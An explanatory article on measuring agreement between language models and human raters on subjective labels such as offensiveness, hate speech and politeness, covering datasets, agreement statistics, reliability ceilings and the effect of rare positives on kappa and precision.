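# Agreement between language models and human raters on offensiveness, politeness and other subjective labels

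## Subjective labels, human ratings and measures of agreement

A subjective label is a judgement about a text, such as "offensive", "toxic", "hateful" or "polite", on which careful people can reasonably differ. Websites use these labels to moderate comments, and social scientists use them to study abuse across more posts than anyone could read. Researchers now often use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for the labelling. These models can cost less than human raters, the people who assign labels or scores to texts, and can spare them from reading the worst posts. To test whether a model's labels can replace human ones, researchers collect both for the same texts and measure their agreement, which is how closely the two sets match.

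In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) asked volunteers whether the line "Justice for yellow man lol" was hate speech. All the Asian, Black and Latino volunteers who rated it said it was. The white volunteers averaged 0.33 on a scale from −1 (not hate speech) to 1 (hate speech), with the spread that two votes for and one against would produce. Readers can take the line as a slur, a clumsy joke or even a show of support, and the text alone does not settle which reading is right.

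Subjective labels such as offensiveness have no answer key, and a majority vote only records which opinion was more common among the people asked. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with text), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue that some beliefs about hatefulness have wider support than others but that there is no single objective truth. Disagreement is common. When Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, had ten people judge each of more than 100,000 Wikipedia comments for personal attacks, most comments did not get a unanimous judgment. But Röttger and colleagues point out that raters can agree very well, with hardly any instructions, on a collection that contains only clear hate and clear non-hate.

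### The steps of a comparison

Researchers first choose the texts, and this choice partly determines how hard the texts are to label and how many have the property in question. A text that has the property is a positive, and the share of positives in a collection is its base rate. Wulczyn and colleagues drew 37,611 comments at random from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and most raters saw an attack in only 0.9% of them. To get enough attacks to train a classifier, they added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for attacking others. Most raters saw an attack in 16.9% of these, although the question and the kind of rater were the same.

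Most labelling projects use three to five raters per text, according to *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). Wulczyn and colleagues chose ten after finding that more ratings improved the result very little.

The researchers then usually combine the answers into one label per text, by majority vote or by averaging. A majority vote discards the size of the majority, so a comment that seven of ten raters call an attack gets the same label as one that all ten do. Keeping the share (0.7 against 1.0) preserves the difference, and Wulczyn and colleagues found that classifiers trained on the shares predicted even the majority label better than classifiers trained on that label itself. An average can hide disagreement, since a score of 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 may mean that everyone found the text middling or that half the raters chose 1 and half chose 5.

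Most studies then ask the model the question zero-shot, meaning without labelled examples. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) asked three models (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all since superseded) each question in three wordings, which gave up to nine model labels per text. Models tend to answer in sentences, so the researchers used GPT-4o mini again to shorten answers such as "yes, the text is toxic" to "yes".

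The model should answer the same question as the raters, but sometimes it answers a related one. In the study by Santy and colleagues, volunteers judged hate speech, which is abuse aimed at a group for its religion, origin or a similar trait. Brown and colleagues note that the study's prompt for GPT-4 covered a much broader category, "rude, hateful, aggressive, or unreasonable language". An insult to somebody's cooking fits that category but is not hate speech. When Brown and colleagues reused the ratings, they chose the term "toxicity" to cover both, but the volunteers had judged only hate speech, so some of the measured disagreement is probably about the meaning of the question rather than the texts.

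Studies also differ in the last step, comparing the two sets of labels. Brown and colleagues skipped aggregation and checked each model label against each individual rater's answer, counting a match or a mismatch. Santy and colleagues averaged the answers within each group of raters and correlated the averages with the model's output. Both report how far a model agrees with people, but their figures are on different scales and should not be compared directly.

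### Personal reactions and rulebooks

Röttger and colleagues tested how much it matters whether raters are asked "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" or "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" They randomly divided 60 crowd workers in the UK into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts. One group got the personal question and was asked to ignore what other people might think. The second group got the criteria question with detailed guidelines, and the third got it with a one-sentence definition of hate speech.

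| Instructions | Average agreement between raters | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| One-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The detailed guidelines accounted for nearly all the difference in agreement. Raters who had only the short definition agreed no more than raters who followed their own feelings, and probably did the same. The researchers had picked posts on which three earlier raters split two to one, so the low kappas are lower than they would be for an ordinary sample. The groups can still be compared because they all saw the same posts.

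In descriptive annotation, raters give their personal reactions, while in rule-based annotation, which Röttger and colleagues call "prescriptive", they apply a set of rules. A company needs descriptive labels to learn what its users will find offensive and rule-based labels to enforce its content policy. With descriptive labels, a model that agrees with the majority has predicted a common reaction, and the raters who dissent have made no mistake. With rule-based labels, a model that agrees has applied the policy as the raters did, and dissent among the raters points to a mistake or a gap in the rules. A model could easily do well on one kind of label and badly on the other, particularly if it hasn't been given the rules.

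Many collections of labels fall somewhere between asking raters for their own opinions and asking them to apply set criteria. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 11 English-language collections on hate speech and other abuse and could not place two of them clearly on either side. One of the two gave raters detailed criteria for hate speech, but these included whether a post "uses a *problematic* hashtag", which left raters to decide what counted as problematic. When raters disagree in such a collection, it is hard to tell whether they hold different opinions or read the instructions differently.

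### Datasets that many comparisons share

Few collections record each rater's separate answer along with some facts about the rater, so researchers return to the same ones.

In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens present POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people, recruited through the survey platform Prolific to match the US population in sex, age and race. Those totals cover four tasks, two of which (answering questions about a passage and rewriting emails) have no bearing on subjective labels. The other two, rating offensiveness and rating politeness, are clearly descriptive. For offensiveness, 262 raters scored Reddit comments from 1, "not offensive at all", to 5, "very offensive". Pei and Jurgens took many comments from the middle of the range, where they expected a rater's background to matter most. For politeness, 506 raters imagined receiving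 an email from a colleague and scored it from 1 to 5. The emails included 1,372 from the archive of the energy company Enron and 2,346 versions that earlier participants had rewritten to sound more polite. The originals averaged 2.8 and the rewritten ones 3.6.

The Wikipedia comments of Wulczyn and colleagues date from 2004 to 2015. Raters hired through the crowdsourcing site Crowdflower judged whether each comment contained a personal attack or harassment. In a companion release, *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, raters judged whether each comment was a toxic or a healthy contribution. Brown and colleagues used this version. The descriptive label fits these data less well because Wulczyn and colleagues tried several wordings, kept the one on which raters agreed most, and removed raters who scored below 70% on test questions with set answers. Both the choice of wording and the removal of raters raise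 agreement, and the removal assumes that at least some comments have a right answer.

Civil Comments is a much larger dataset of texts from English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017 (*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, 2023). Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, had raters label them for toxicity. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) defines toxicity as anything "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable that would make someone want to leave a conversation". Raters chose between "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic", and 8% of the comments were labelled toxic. Almost 9,000 people took part, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*. Most comments had between three and ten raters, though a few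 had thousands.

Santy and colleagues took 300 texts from Dynahate, an existing hate speech collection, and had volunteers rate them on the website LabintheWild. Instead of payment, the volunteers saw how their answers compared with those of an AI system and of people like themselves. In a parallel task, 612 volunteers rated how socially acceptable actions were in 300 everyday situations.

For DICES, Aroyo and colleagues used conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They asked raters whether each conversation contained harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political statements or breaches of certain content policies. A "yes" to any of these marks the conversation as unsafe. Unusually, every rater judged every conversation in the smaller of the dataset's two parts, so comparisons between raters do not depend on which conversations each rater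 saw.

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) drew comments from the Wikipedia and Civil Comments data and had people in 21 countries score them from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Half of the comments were likely to divide raters because their earlier toxicity scores lay near the midpoint. Half of the raters received a definition of extremely offensive language, and the other half relied on their own. All the comments were in English, whatever the rater's first language.

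| Dataset | Texts | Raters | Ratings per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPQUORN, offensiveness | 1,500 Reddit comments | 262, US | 8.7 on average |
| POPQUORN, politeness | 3,718 emails | 506, US | 6.7 on average |
| Wikipedia, personal attacks | 115,737 discussion comments | Crowdflower workers | about 10 |
| Civil Comments | 1.8 million news-site comments | almost 9,000 | mostly 3 to 10 |
| NLPositionality, hate speech | 300 Dynahate texts | 484 volunteers, many countries | about 17 on average |
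| DICES-990 | 990 chatbot conversations | 173, US and India | 60 to 70 |
| DICES-350 | 350 chatbot conversations | 123, US (104 after quality checks) | 104 after quality checks |
| D3CODE | 4,554 online comments | 4,309, in 21 countries | at least 24 |

### Measures of agreement

Suppose raters and a model each score 100 comments for offensiveness from 1 to 5, and a researcher rounds the raters' mean score for each comment to a whole number. In the table of invented counts, the rows give the raters' rounded mean and the columns give the model's score.

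| Raters' score | Model: 1 | Model: 2 | Model: 3 | Model: 4 | Model: 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 7 | 19 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 30 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 20 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 20 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 23 | 32 | 21 | 16 | 8 | 100 |

*Exact agreement* is the share of texts with identical scores. The diagonal sums to 15 + 19 + 9 + 8 + 5 = 56, so exact agreement is 0.56. This measure treats a 4 in place of a 5 the same as a 1 in place of a 5.

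*Mean absolute error* is the average distance between the two scores, regardless of which is higher, so a lower value means closer agreement. In the table, 38 comments are one point apart and six are two points apart, so the error is (38 × 1 + 6 × 2) / 100 = 0.50, or half a point on the scale.

*Correlation* measures whether the scores rise and fall together. The usual version, Pearson's r, runs from −1 to 1. It is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations, which here is 1.262 / (1.269 × 1.228) = 0.81. A constant offset does not affect correlation, as James (2026) stresses in *Counting on Consensus*. If raters used only the scores 1 to 4 and a model always went one point higher, r would be 1 while exact agreement would be zero. A study that reports only correlations may therefore miss a model that is consistently too severe.

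The remaining measures need yes-or-no labels, so a score of 3 or more counts as "offensive". The raters' scores then give 50 positives and 50 negatives.

| | Model: offensive | Model: not offensive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters: offensive | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Raters: not offensive | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

Exact agreement, also called accuracy for yes-or-no labels, is now (40 + 45) / 100 = 0.85. It rose from 0.56 even though no scores changed, because two different scores now count as agreement if they fall on the same side of the cut at 3.

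*Precision* is the share of flagged texts that are truly positive, here 40 / 45 = 0.89. *Recall*, or sensitivity, is the share of truly positive texts that the model flags, 40 / 50 = 0.80. *Specificity* is the share of truly negative texts that it leaves unflagged, 45 / 50 = 0.90. In all three definitions, "truly" means only "according to the aggregate label". *F1* combines precision and recall into one figure, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.84 here. It does not count the 45 comments that are harmless according to both the model's output and the aggregate label.

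*Kappa*, in the form that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects exact agreement for chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, here 0.85. Pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random in its usual proportions. The human raters label 50% of the comments offensive and the model labels 45% offensive, so by chance both would choose "offensive" for 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.225 of the comments and "not offensive" for 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.275. Pₑ is the sum of these, 0.50, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. When one label is much more common than the other, Pₑ rises, and precision, F1 and kappa can all change a great deal even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

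Kappa also depends on how many categories the scale has. It is only 0.43 on all five scores of the larger table. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, is 0.80 on the same scores if the penalty grows with the square of the distance between the two ratings. Researchers often describe ranges of kappa with words such as "moderate" or "substantial", but James notes that the cut-offs are not universally accepted. One set of ratings can yield 0.43, 0.70 or 0.80, so these words mean little unless researchers also state which version of kappa they used.

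Cohen's kappa compares two raters at a time. For larger groups, researchers use Fleiss' kappa, as Röttger and colleagues did, or Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha also works when different people rate different texts, so it suits most of the datasets above. Alpha among the human raters is modest, at 0.29 for offensiveness and 0.43 for politeness in POPQUORN, and 0.45 for personal attacks on Wikipedia. These figures measure agreement between individual raters, and an average of eight or nine people's ratings is more stable than any single rating.

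## How disagreement among raters limits a model's agreement

Suppose 6 of 10 raters call a comment offensive and a model must give one answer. It will agree with a randomly drawn rater 60% of the time if it answers "offensive" and 40% of the time if it answers "not offensive", so no model can score above 60% on this comment. The maximum agreement for a text is the share of raters who chose its most common label, and the maximum for a collection is the average of those shares. If half the texts in a collection split 6 to 4 and half split 95 to 5, the maximum is (60% + 95%) / 2 = 77.5%.

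Matching individual raters 75% of the time is therefore close to the best a model can do on this collection, though the same score would be poor on texts that nearly everyone rates the same way. This limit disappears if researchers compare the model with the raters' majority label instead. A model that always gives the majority's answer scores 77.5% against individual raters and 100% against the majority label.

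### Agreement with one rater and with an average

Scores on a numerical scale have a similar ceiling. To calculate it, split each rating into two parts:

rating = shared part + personal remainder

A rater's score for a text is the sum of a shared part and a personal remainder. The shared part is the average score that the whole pool of raters would give the text, and the remainder is how far the rater's own score lies above or below that average. If T is the variance of the shared part across texts, E is the variance of the remainders, and different raters' remainders are independent, then the reliability of a single rating is the fraction of the total variance that comes from the shared part, R₁ = T / (T + E).

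Now average the ratings of n people. The shared part stays the same because it is common to all of them. The sum of n unrelated remainders has a variance of nE, and dividing a sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves E/n. With nine raters, the variance of the remainder falls to a ninth. The reliability of the average is then

Rₙ = T / (T + E/n) = nR₁ / (1 + (n − 1)R₁)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. A second formula, which the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904, converts reliability into a limit on correlation:

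observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

The true correlation here is between the model's scores and the shared part of the ratings. (The full formula also multiplies by the square root of the model's own reliability, which is close to 1 if the model gives the same score every time.) A perfect model has a true correlation of 1, so the highest correlation it can reach with the ratings is the square root of their reliability. If single-rater reliability is 0.3, a perfect model reaches √0.3 ≈ 0.55 against one rater. The average of nine raters has a reliability of 2.7 / 3.4 ≈ 0.79, so the same model reaches 0.89 against that average.

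| Raters averaged | Ceiling if single-rater reliability is 0.3 | Ceiling if single-rater reliability is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

A reliability of 0.3 is realistic for offensiveness. The offensiveness ratings in POPQUORN, which has about nine ratings per comment, had an alpha of 0.29, and alpha is roughly equivalent to single-rater reliability. In that dataset, a model's correlation of 0.5 would be nearly the maximum possible with individual raters but well below the maximum with their averages.

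*Rating the Raters* (2026) reports both agreement among human raters and agreement between models and humans on seven questions about hateful comments. Alpha among the human raters was 0.72 for insult and 0.55 for dehumanization. Weighted kappa between nine language models and the median human answer averaged 0.87 for insult and 0.73 for dehumanization. Kappa with the median was higher than alpha among the raters on all seven questions. One would expect this even if the models were no better than people at reading the comments, because a median, like a mean, removes much of what is particular to each rater.

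The derivation breaks down if raters' remainders are related, for instance because a project recruited people with similar views. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, give a more general formula for the error of an average of k judgments:

mean squared error = bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k

V is the variance of one judgment around the group's own average, and γ is the correlation between two people's errors. Only the last term shrinks as k grows. If γ is 0.2, a fifth of the variance remains no matter how many people from the same group take part, and so does any bias they all share. High reliability means that another sample from the same pool would give similar averages, but a different pool might not.

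### What predicts a match with an individual rater

Brown and colleagues tested how much rater disagreement matters in practice. Their four tasks were hate speech in NLPositionality, offensiveness and politeness in POPQUORN, and toxicity in Wikipedia comments. The Wikipedia collection was too large to label in full, so they sampled 2,095 comments, spread evenly over different levels of disagreement. Using three prompt wordings, they collected 75,223 labels from three models.

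They measured disagreement by normalized label entropy:

entropy = −Σ p(x) log p(x) / log n

Here p(x) is the share of raters who chose label x, and n is the number of labels. Entropy is 0 if all raters choose the same label and 1 if they divide evenly among all n labels. With two labels, a split of 95 to 5 has an entropy of 0.29, and a split of 6 to 4 has an entropy of 0.97.

For each task, the researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a match while the others stay fixed. The factors were label entropy, the model, the prompt's wording, and the rater's gender, race and education (the Wikipedia data do not record race). Label entropy was by far the strongest predictor on all four tasks, and the models matched raters less often as entropy rose.

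The choice of model had a smaller and less consistent effect. Llama and Gemini matched raters less often than GPT-4o mini did on hate speech and politeness, but Llama matched them more often on offensiveness. The wording of the prompt mattered even less. The rater's background also made little difference, with estimated probabilities of agreement between 0.46 and 0.55 for every group. The models agreed more with white raters on offensiveness and politeness but more with non-white raters on hate speech. These results barely changed when the researchers left entropy out of the regression, so including it had not masked a larger effect of background.

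Part of the entropy result is arithmetic. If a model always gives the majority's answer, its odds of matching a random rater are 19 to 1 on a text that splits raters 95 to 5, but only 1.5 to 1 on a text that splits them 60 to 40. The regression would show a very strong effect of entropy even though this model never gets a majority label wrong. Brown and colleagues note that a split vote leaves fewer raters for a model to agree with. They also suggest that models have difficulty with the same texts as people, which may well be true, but their regression cannot separate the two explanations. A better test would compare how often the models choose the majority label on contested and clear texts, because a model could score 100% on both.

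### Cross-replication reliability

Another approach is to compare the agreement between models and people with the agreement within each group. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021) developed a method for this, called xRR, in *Cross-replication Reliability*. They objected to the custom of requiring a kappa of at least 0.6, since typical values for judgments of online toxicity are only 0.2 to 0.4. Their data were four million judgments of facial expressions in videos, made by raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur.

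The method starts with cross-kappa, which pairs each rating from one group with each rating of the same item from the other group:

κₓ = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average over these pairs. Expected disagreement is the same average when the two ratings can come from any two items. Cross-kappa is low if either group disagrees internally, so the last step divides by the agreement within the groups:

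normalized κₓ = κₓ / √(kappa within group 1 × kappa within group 2)

Suppose the raters in a project have a kappa of 0.5, and researchers repeat the project with new raters from the same pool. Cross-kappa will be about 0.5, which looks mediocre, but normalized cross-kappa will be about 1. The normalization divides in the same way as Spearman's correction, but uses kappa in place of correlation.

Piot, Otero and colleagues applied xRR to hate speech in *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?* (December 2025). They used posts with exactly three human labels and collected three more labels for each from small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo and a version of Llama trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1.

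| Dataset | Posts | Mean kappa among people | Mean kappa among models | Normalized κₓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETESTS (Spanish) | 9,906 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| HateXplain (English) | 20,109 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Measuring Hate Speech (English) | 9,133 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.41 |

If disagreement among people were all that limited the models' agreement with them, the values in the last column would be close to 1. Piot and colleagues conclude that the models partly reproduce human labelling but still diverge from it after the correction. The divergence is probably larger than it appears in the table, because the formula also divides by the models' very low agreement with one another. Working backwards from the table gives a cross-kappa of only 0.12 to 0.15. Dividing this by the square root of the human kappa, which corrects for human disagreement alone, gives 0.16 to 0.20.

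The three models also differed greatly, although xRR treats the members of a group as interchangeable. Nemo's kappa with individual people was around 0.3 on every dataset, while the other two models' kappas were near zero. On HateXplain, Nemo wrongly flagged 7,175 posts and the DeepSeek model 447, and kappa falls when raters use a label at such different rates. Correcting Nemo's kappa of 0.31 on that dataset for human disagreement gives 0.31 / √0.51 = 0.43, so even the best of the three models was far below the limit set by human disagreement.

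These results are weak evidence about stronger models. Piot and colleagues ran compressed versions of the models, gave them no definition of hate speech and allowed only a one-word answer, which stopped the DeepSeek model from reasoning first.

### Whether a model can beat the average rater

Models can also look better than people at matching average ratings. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) used 555 everyday scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview, that Americans had rated for appropriateness from 0 to 9. There were also 555 participants, each of whom had rated 50 scenarios. GPT-4.5's scores were closer to the average ratings than any participant's, with a mean absolute error of 0.68. When the researchers rounded the model's scores to whole numbers, as participants had to do, they were still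 closer than those of 553 participants.

However, the prompt asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating, while the participants gave their own. A participant who knew the average perfectly but disagreed with it would have counted as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the difference and reply that people who rate appropriateness are really reporting what they think the shared norm is. That is plausible for crying on a bus but less convincing for offensiveness, particularly when the instructions ask for a personal reaction.

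When raters disagree widely, a program can come closer to the average rating than a typical rater does, even if it ignores the text. With a single-rater reliability of 0.3, real differences between texts account for 30% of the variance in ratings and the personal remainder for 70%. If the total variance is 1, a program that gives every comment the collection's average score would have a mean squared error of 0.3 against the pool's average for each comment, compared with 0.7 for a typical rater. GPT-4.5 did far better than such a program, since its estimates explained 89% of the variance in the average ratings, but a claim that a model beats the average rater needs to be reported with a figure of this kind.

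A model that stays near the consensus has the same advantage with yes-or-no labels. If 60% of a large pool call a comment offensive, two randomly drawn raters agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, while a model that answers "offensive" agrees with 60% of the raters. The advantage also affects the test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which leaves out one rater at a time and checks whether the model or the missing rater is closer to the rest. The resulting "winning rate" is useful for replacing one rater on a panel. It is less useful for replacing the whole panel, because a model can win every comparison without ever expressing the minority's view.

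Amin and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving people and models the same task. They asked both to estimate what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each of 120 comments toxic, and checked the answers against ratings from at least 50 members of that group. The GPT models they tested had lower errors than a single person guessing for all three groups, and people tended to guess too low. So the models' advantage on this task does not come only from comparing a prediction with an opinion. But people were better than most of the models at identifying the comments on which men and non-binary people would differ.

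In the same study, a model's estimate of women's opinions was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's ratings. This is a weak standard, because an average of so few ratings is very noisy. If 60% of a group would call a comment toxic, using a single member's yes-or-no answer to estimate that share gives an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model that estimated the share at 20% would have a lower squared error, 0.16, despite being off by 40 percentage points.

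Collecting more human ratings keeps reducing this error, but asking the same model again helps little because it mostly repeats its mistakes. Different models also often make the same mistakes. In the data of Strimling and colleagues, four models' errors had pairwise correlations of 0.29 to 0.60. Three of the four rated reading in church as much less appropriate than people did, possibly because the participants were thinking of hymns and scripture.

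### Predicting how far raters will disagree

Two comments can have the same majority label even if raters split 95 to 5 on one and 6 to 4 on the other, but a moderator may want a second opinion only on the contested one. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested whether models can tell such texts apart. They tested models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters on five sets of labels covering hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot answers.

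Predicting how raters would split was a different skill from predicting their majority label. The researchers either asked a model directly what share of raters would say yes, or asked it ten times for the most likely label and counted the answers. Asking directly gave better predictions of disagreement in 95% of comparisons, but asking ten times usually gave better predictions of the majority label. Increasing model size also improved predictions of the majority label more than predictions of disagreement.

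On hate speech, the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement averaged about 0.4. On the most contested posts, where between one third and two thirds of raters applied the label, the models' estimates of that share were wrong by 21 to 24 percentage points on average. Answering "50%" every time would have been wrong by at most 17 points. The models evidently predicted more agreement than there was.

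A model's confidence is only a partial guide to disagreement among raters. Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) found in *The Ghost Annotator* that four small models became less certain as raters disagreed more. But when the models chose a label that no rater had chosen, the larger ones (7 or 8 billion parameters) were more confident than the smaller ones (1 or 1.5 billion). Some of these labels may be reasonable, since three of the four datasets had only about six raters per text and another rater might have chosen them.

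The evidence on step-by-step reasoning is mixed. Ni and colleagues compared ordinary chat models with models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, which had learned to reason at length on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. On the most contested texts, the reasoning models did better in only 18% of comparisons, and longer reasoning rarely helped. Yet ordinary chat models improved in 70% of comparisons when prompted to think step by step. The harm therefore seems to come from the training rather than from reasoning itself.

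The researchers also read the models' reasoning on 40 texts where DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart gave different predictions. In 85% of cases, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning focused on the labelling guidelines and assumed everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat model's took account of raters' different backgrounds. When Amin and colleagues switched on models' reasoning modes, the models similarly shifted from estimating how many people would call a comment toxic towards deciding whether it met a definition of toxicity.

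Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, got a somewhat more favourable result. They tested seven reasoning models on whether one sentence follows from another, and on similar questions, using items with 100 human answers each. In nearly every case, the models came slightly closer to the split in human answers after reasoning than before it. They then gave each model the reasoning that other models had written. On one set of questions, the reasoning text accounted for 99% of the variation in whether a model's top answer was right, but only 9% of the variation in how well it matched the human split. Most of the rest depended on which model was answering. These results need not contradict those of Ni and colleagues, who compared reasoning models with chat models rather than with the same models before reasoning. Reasoning may also affect judgments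 of offensiveness differently from judgments about what follows from a sentence.

Training on human disagreement helps more reliably. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3 on posts that five raters had each judged offensive or not. The model's stated confidence, converted into a predicted share of raters for each label, correlated at 0.58 with the actual shares. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised its accuracy on the majority label from 67% to 70% but left the correlation unchanged. Training on majority labels raised the correlation to 0.63, and training on the raters' actual split raised it to 0.75. Predicting the majority label correctly also raises these correlations, so they overstate how well a model predicts disagreement alone.

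A model's measured accuracy at predicting how raters split is also limited, because a handful of raters gives only a rough estimate of the split. If 60% of a large pool would call a post offensive, the share among five randomly drawn raters will differ from 60% by 17 percentage points on average, so a model that correctly predicted 60% would appear to be wrong by that amount.

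## How rare positive labels distort measures of error

Disagreement among raters limits how well any model can score. Scores can also mislead when few texts are offensive, because a useless model can do very well on some measures and a useful model can do poorly on others. Offensive texts are normally rare outside research collections. Attacks made up 0.9% of Wulczyn and colleagues' random sample of Wikipedia comments, and one audit of Twitter found that 0.29% of tweets were hateful.

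### One model at four base rates

A model with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 90% of offensive texts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Suppose a researcher tests it on four collections of 100,000 texts that differ only in their base rate.

| Base rate | Offensive, flagged | Offensive, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 47,500 |
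| 10% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 4,500 | 85,500 |
| 1% | 900 | 100 | 4,950 | 94,050 |
| 0.3% | 270 | 30 | 4,985 | 94,715 |

Write p for the base rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. The formula for accuracy is then

accuracy = p × Se + (1 − p) × Sp

This is a weighted average of 0.90 and 0.95, so it always lies between them, and it moves towards the specificity as positives become rarer.

For precision, the formula becomes

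precision = p × Se / (p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp))

The same relation is easier to follow as odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a text is offensive by Se / (1 − Sp), which is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. If half the texts are offensive, a flag raises the odds from 1:1 to 18:1. If 1% are offensive, it raises them from 1:99 to 18:99, so most flags are wrong.

For kappa, one also needs the share of texts that the model flags, q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp). Chance agreement is then Pₑ = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and putting this into the formula for kappa gives

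κ = 2p(1 − p)(Se + Sp − 1) / (p(1 − q) + q(1 − p))

At a base rate of 50% this reduces to Se + Sp − 1, or 0.85. As p falls, the numerator shrinks towards zero but the denominator does not, because the model still flags 5% of the harmless texts.

| Base rate | Accuracy | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 94.5% | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 1% | 95.0% | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.3% | 95.0% | 0.05 | 0.09 |

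The model tells offensive texts from harmless ones equally well in all four rows. A researcher could get this spread in kappa within a single project. The two Wikipedia samples of Wulczyn and colleagues have base rates of 0.9% and 16.9%, and the model would have kappas of 0.23 and 0.80 on them.

Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) encountered something similar in *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*. They trained a small model to decide from titles and abstracts which studies belonged in a literature review, and compared its decisions with a human screener's. The screener had included 30% of the 56 abstracts in the first test, but only 34 (0.4%) of the remaining 8,277 in the second.

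| | 56 test abstracts | 8,277 remaining abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30.4% | 0.4% |
| Sensitivity | 94.1% | 91.2% |
| Specificity | 94.9% | 86.4% |
| Accuracy | 94.6% | 86.4% |
| Precision | 88.9% | 2.7% |
| Kappa | 0.875 | 0.045 |

The low base rate explains most of the fall in kappa, but not all of it, because specificity was also lower on the larger set. With the sensitivity and specificity of the small test, kappa would still have fallen to 0.12 at a base rate of 0.4%. The drop in specificity may be due to chance, since the small test contained only 39 abstracts that should have been excluded, and its specificity of 94.9% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 83% to 99%.

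The model had a use despite its low kappa of 0.045. The 1,154 abstracts it picked out contained 31 of the 34 relevant studies, so a person could have skipped about 7,100 abstracts and missed three relevant studies. Whether that is a good trade depends on the review and can't be judged from kappa.

### Comparison with a constant answer

At a base rate of 1%, a program that answers "no" to every text is right 99% of the time, compared with 95% for the useful model. In the screening study, it would have agreed with the human on 99.6% of the abstracts. As *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026) notes, raters can reach high raw agreement just by agreeing on the common negatives.

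When raters answer "no" to 99% of the texts, a program that answers "no" to all of them gets a kappa of 0, which means it agrees with the raters no more than chance would predict. Chance agreement is 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, the same as the observed agreement.

The useful model is more accurate than "always no" only if its correct flags outnumber its false ones, meaning its precision is above 50%. With the sensitivity and specificity used here, that requires a base rate above 1/19, or 5.3%. Civil Comments, where 8% of comments are toxic, would meet that requirement, but a random sample from Wikipedia would not.

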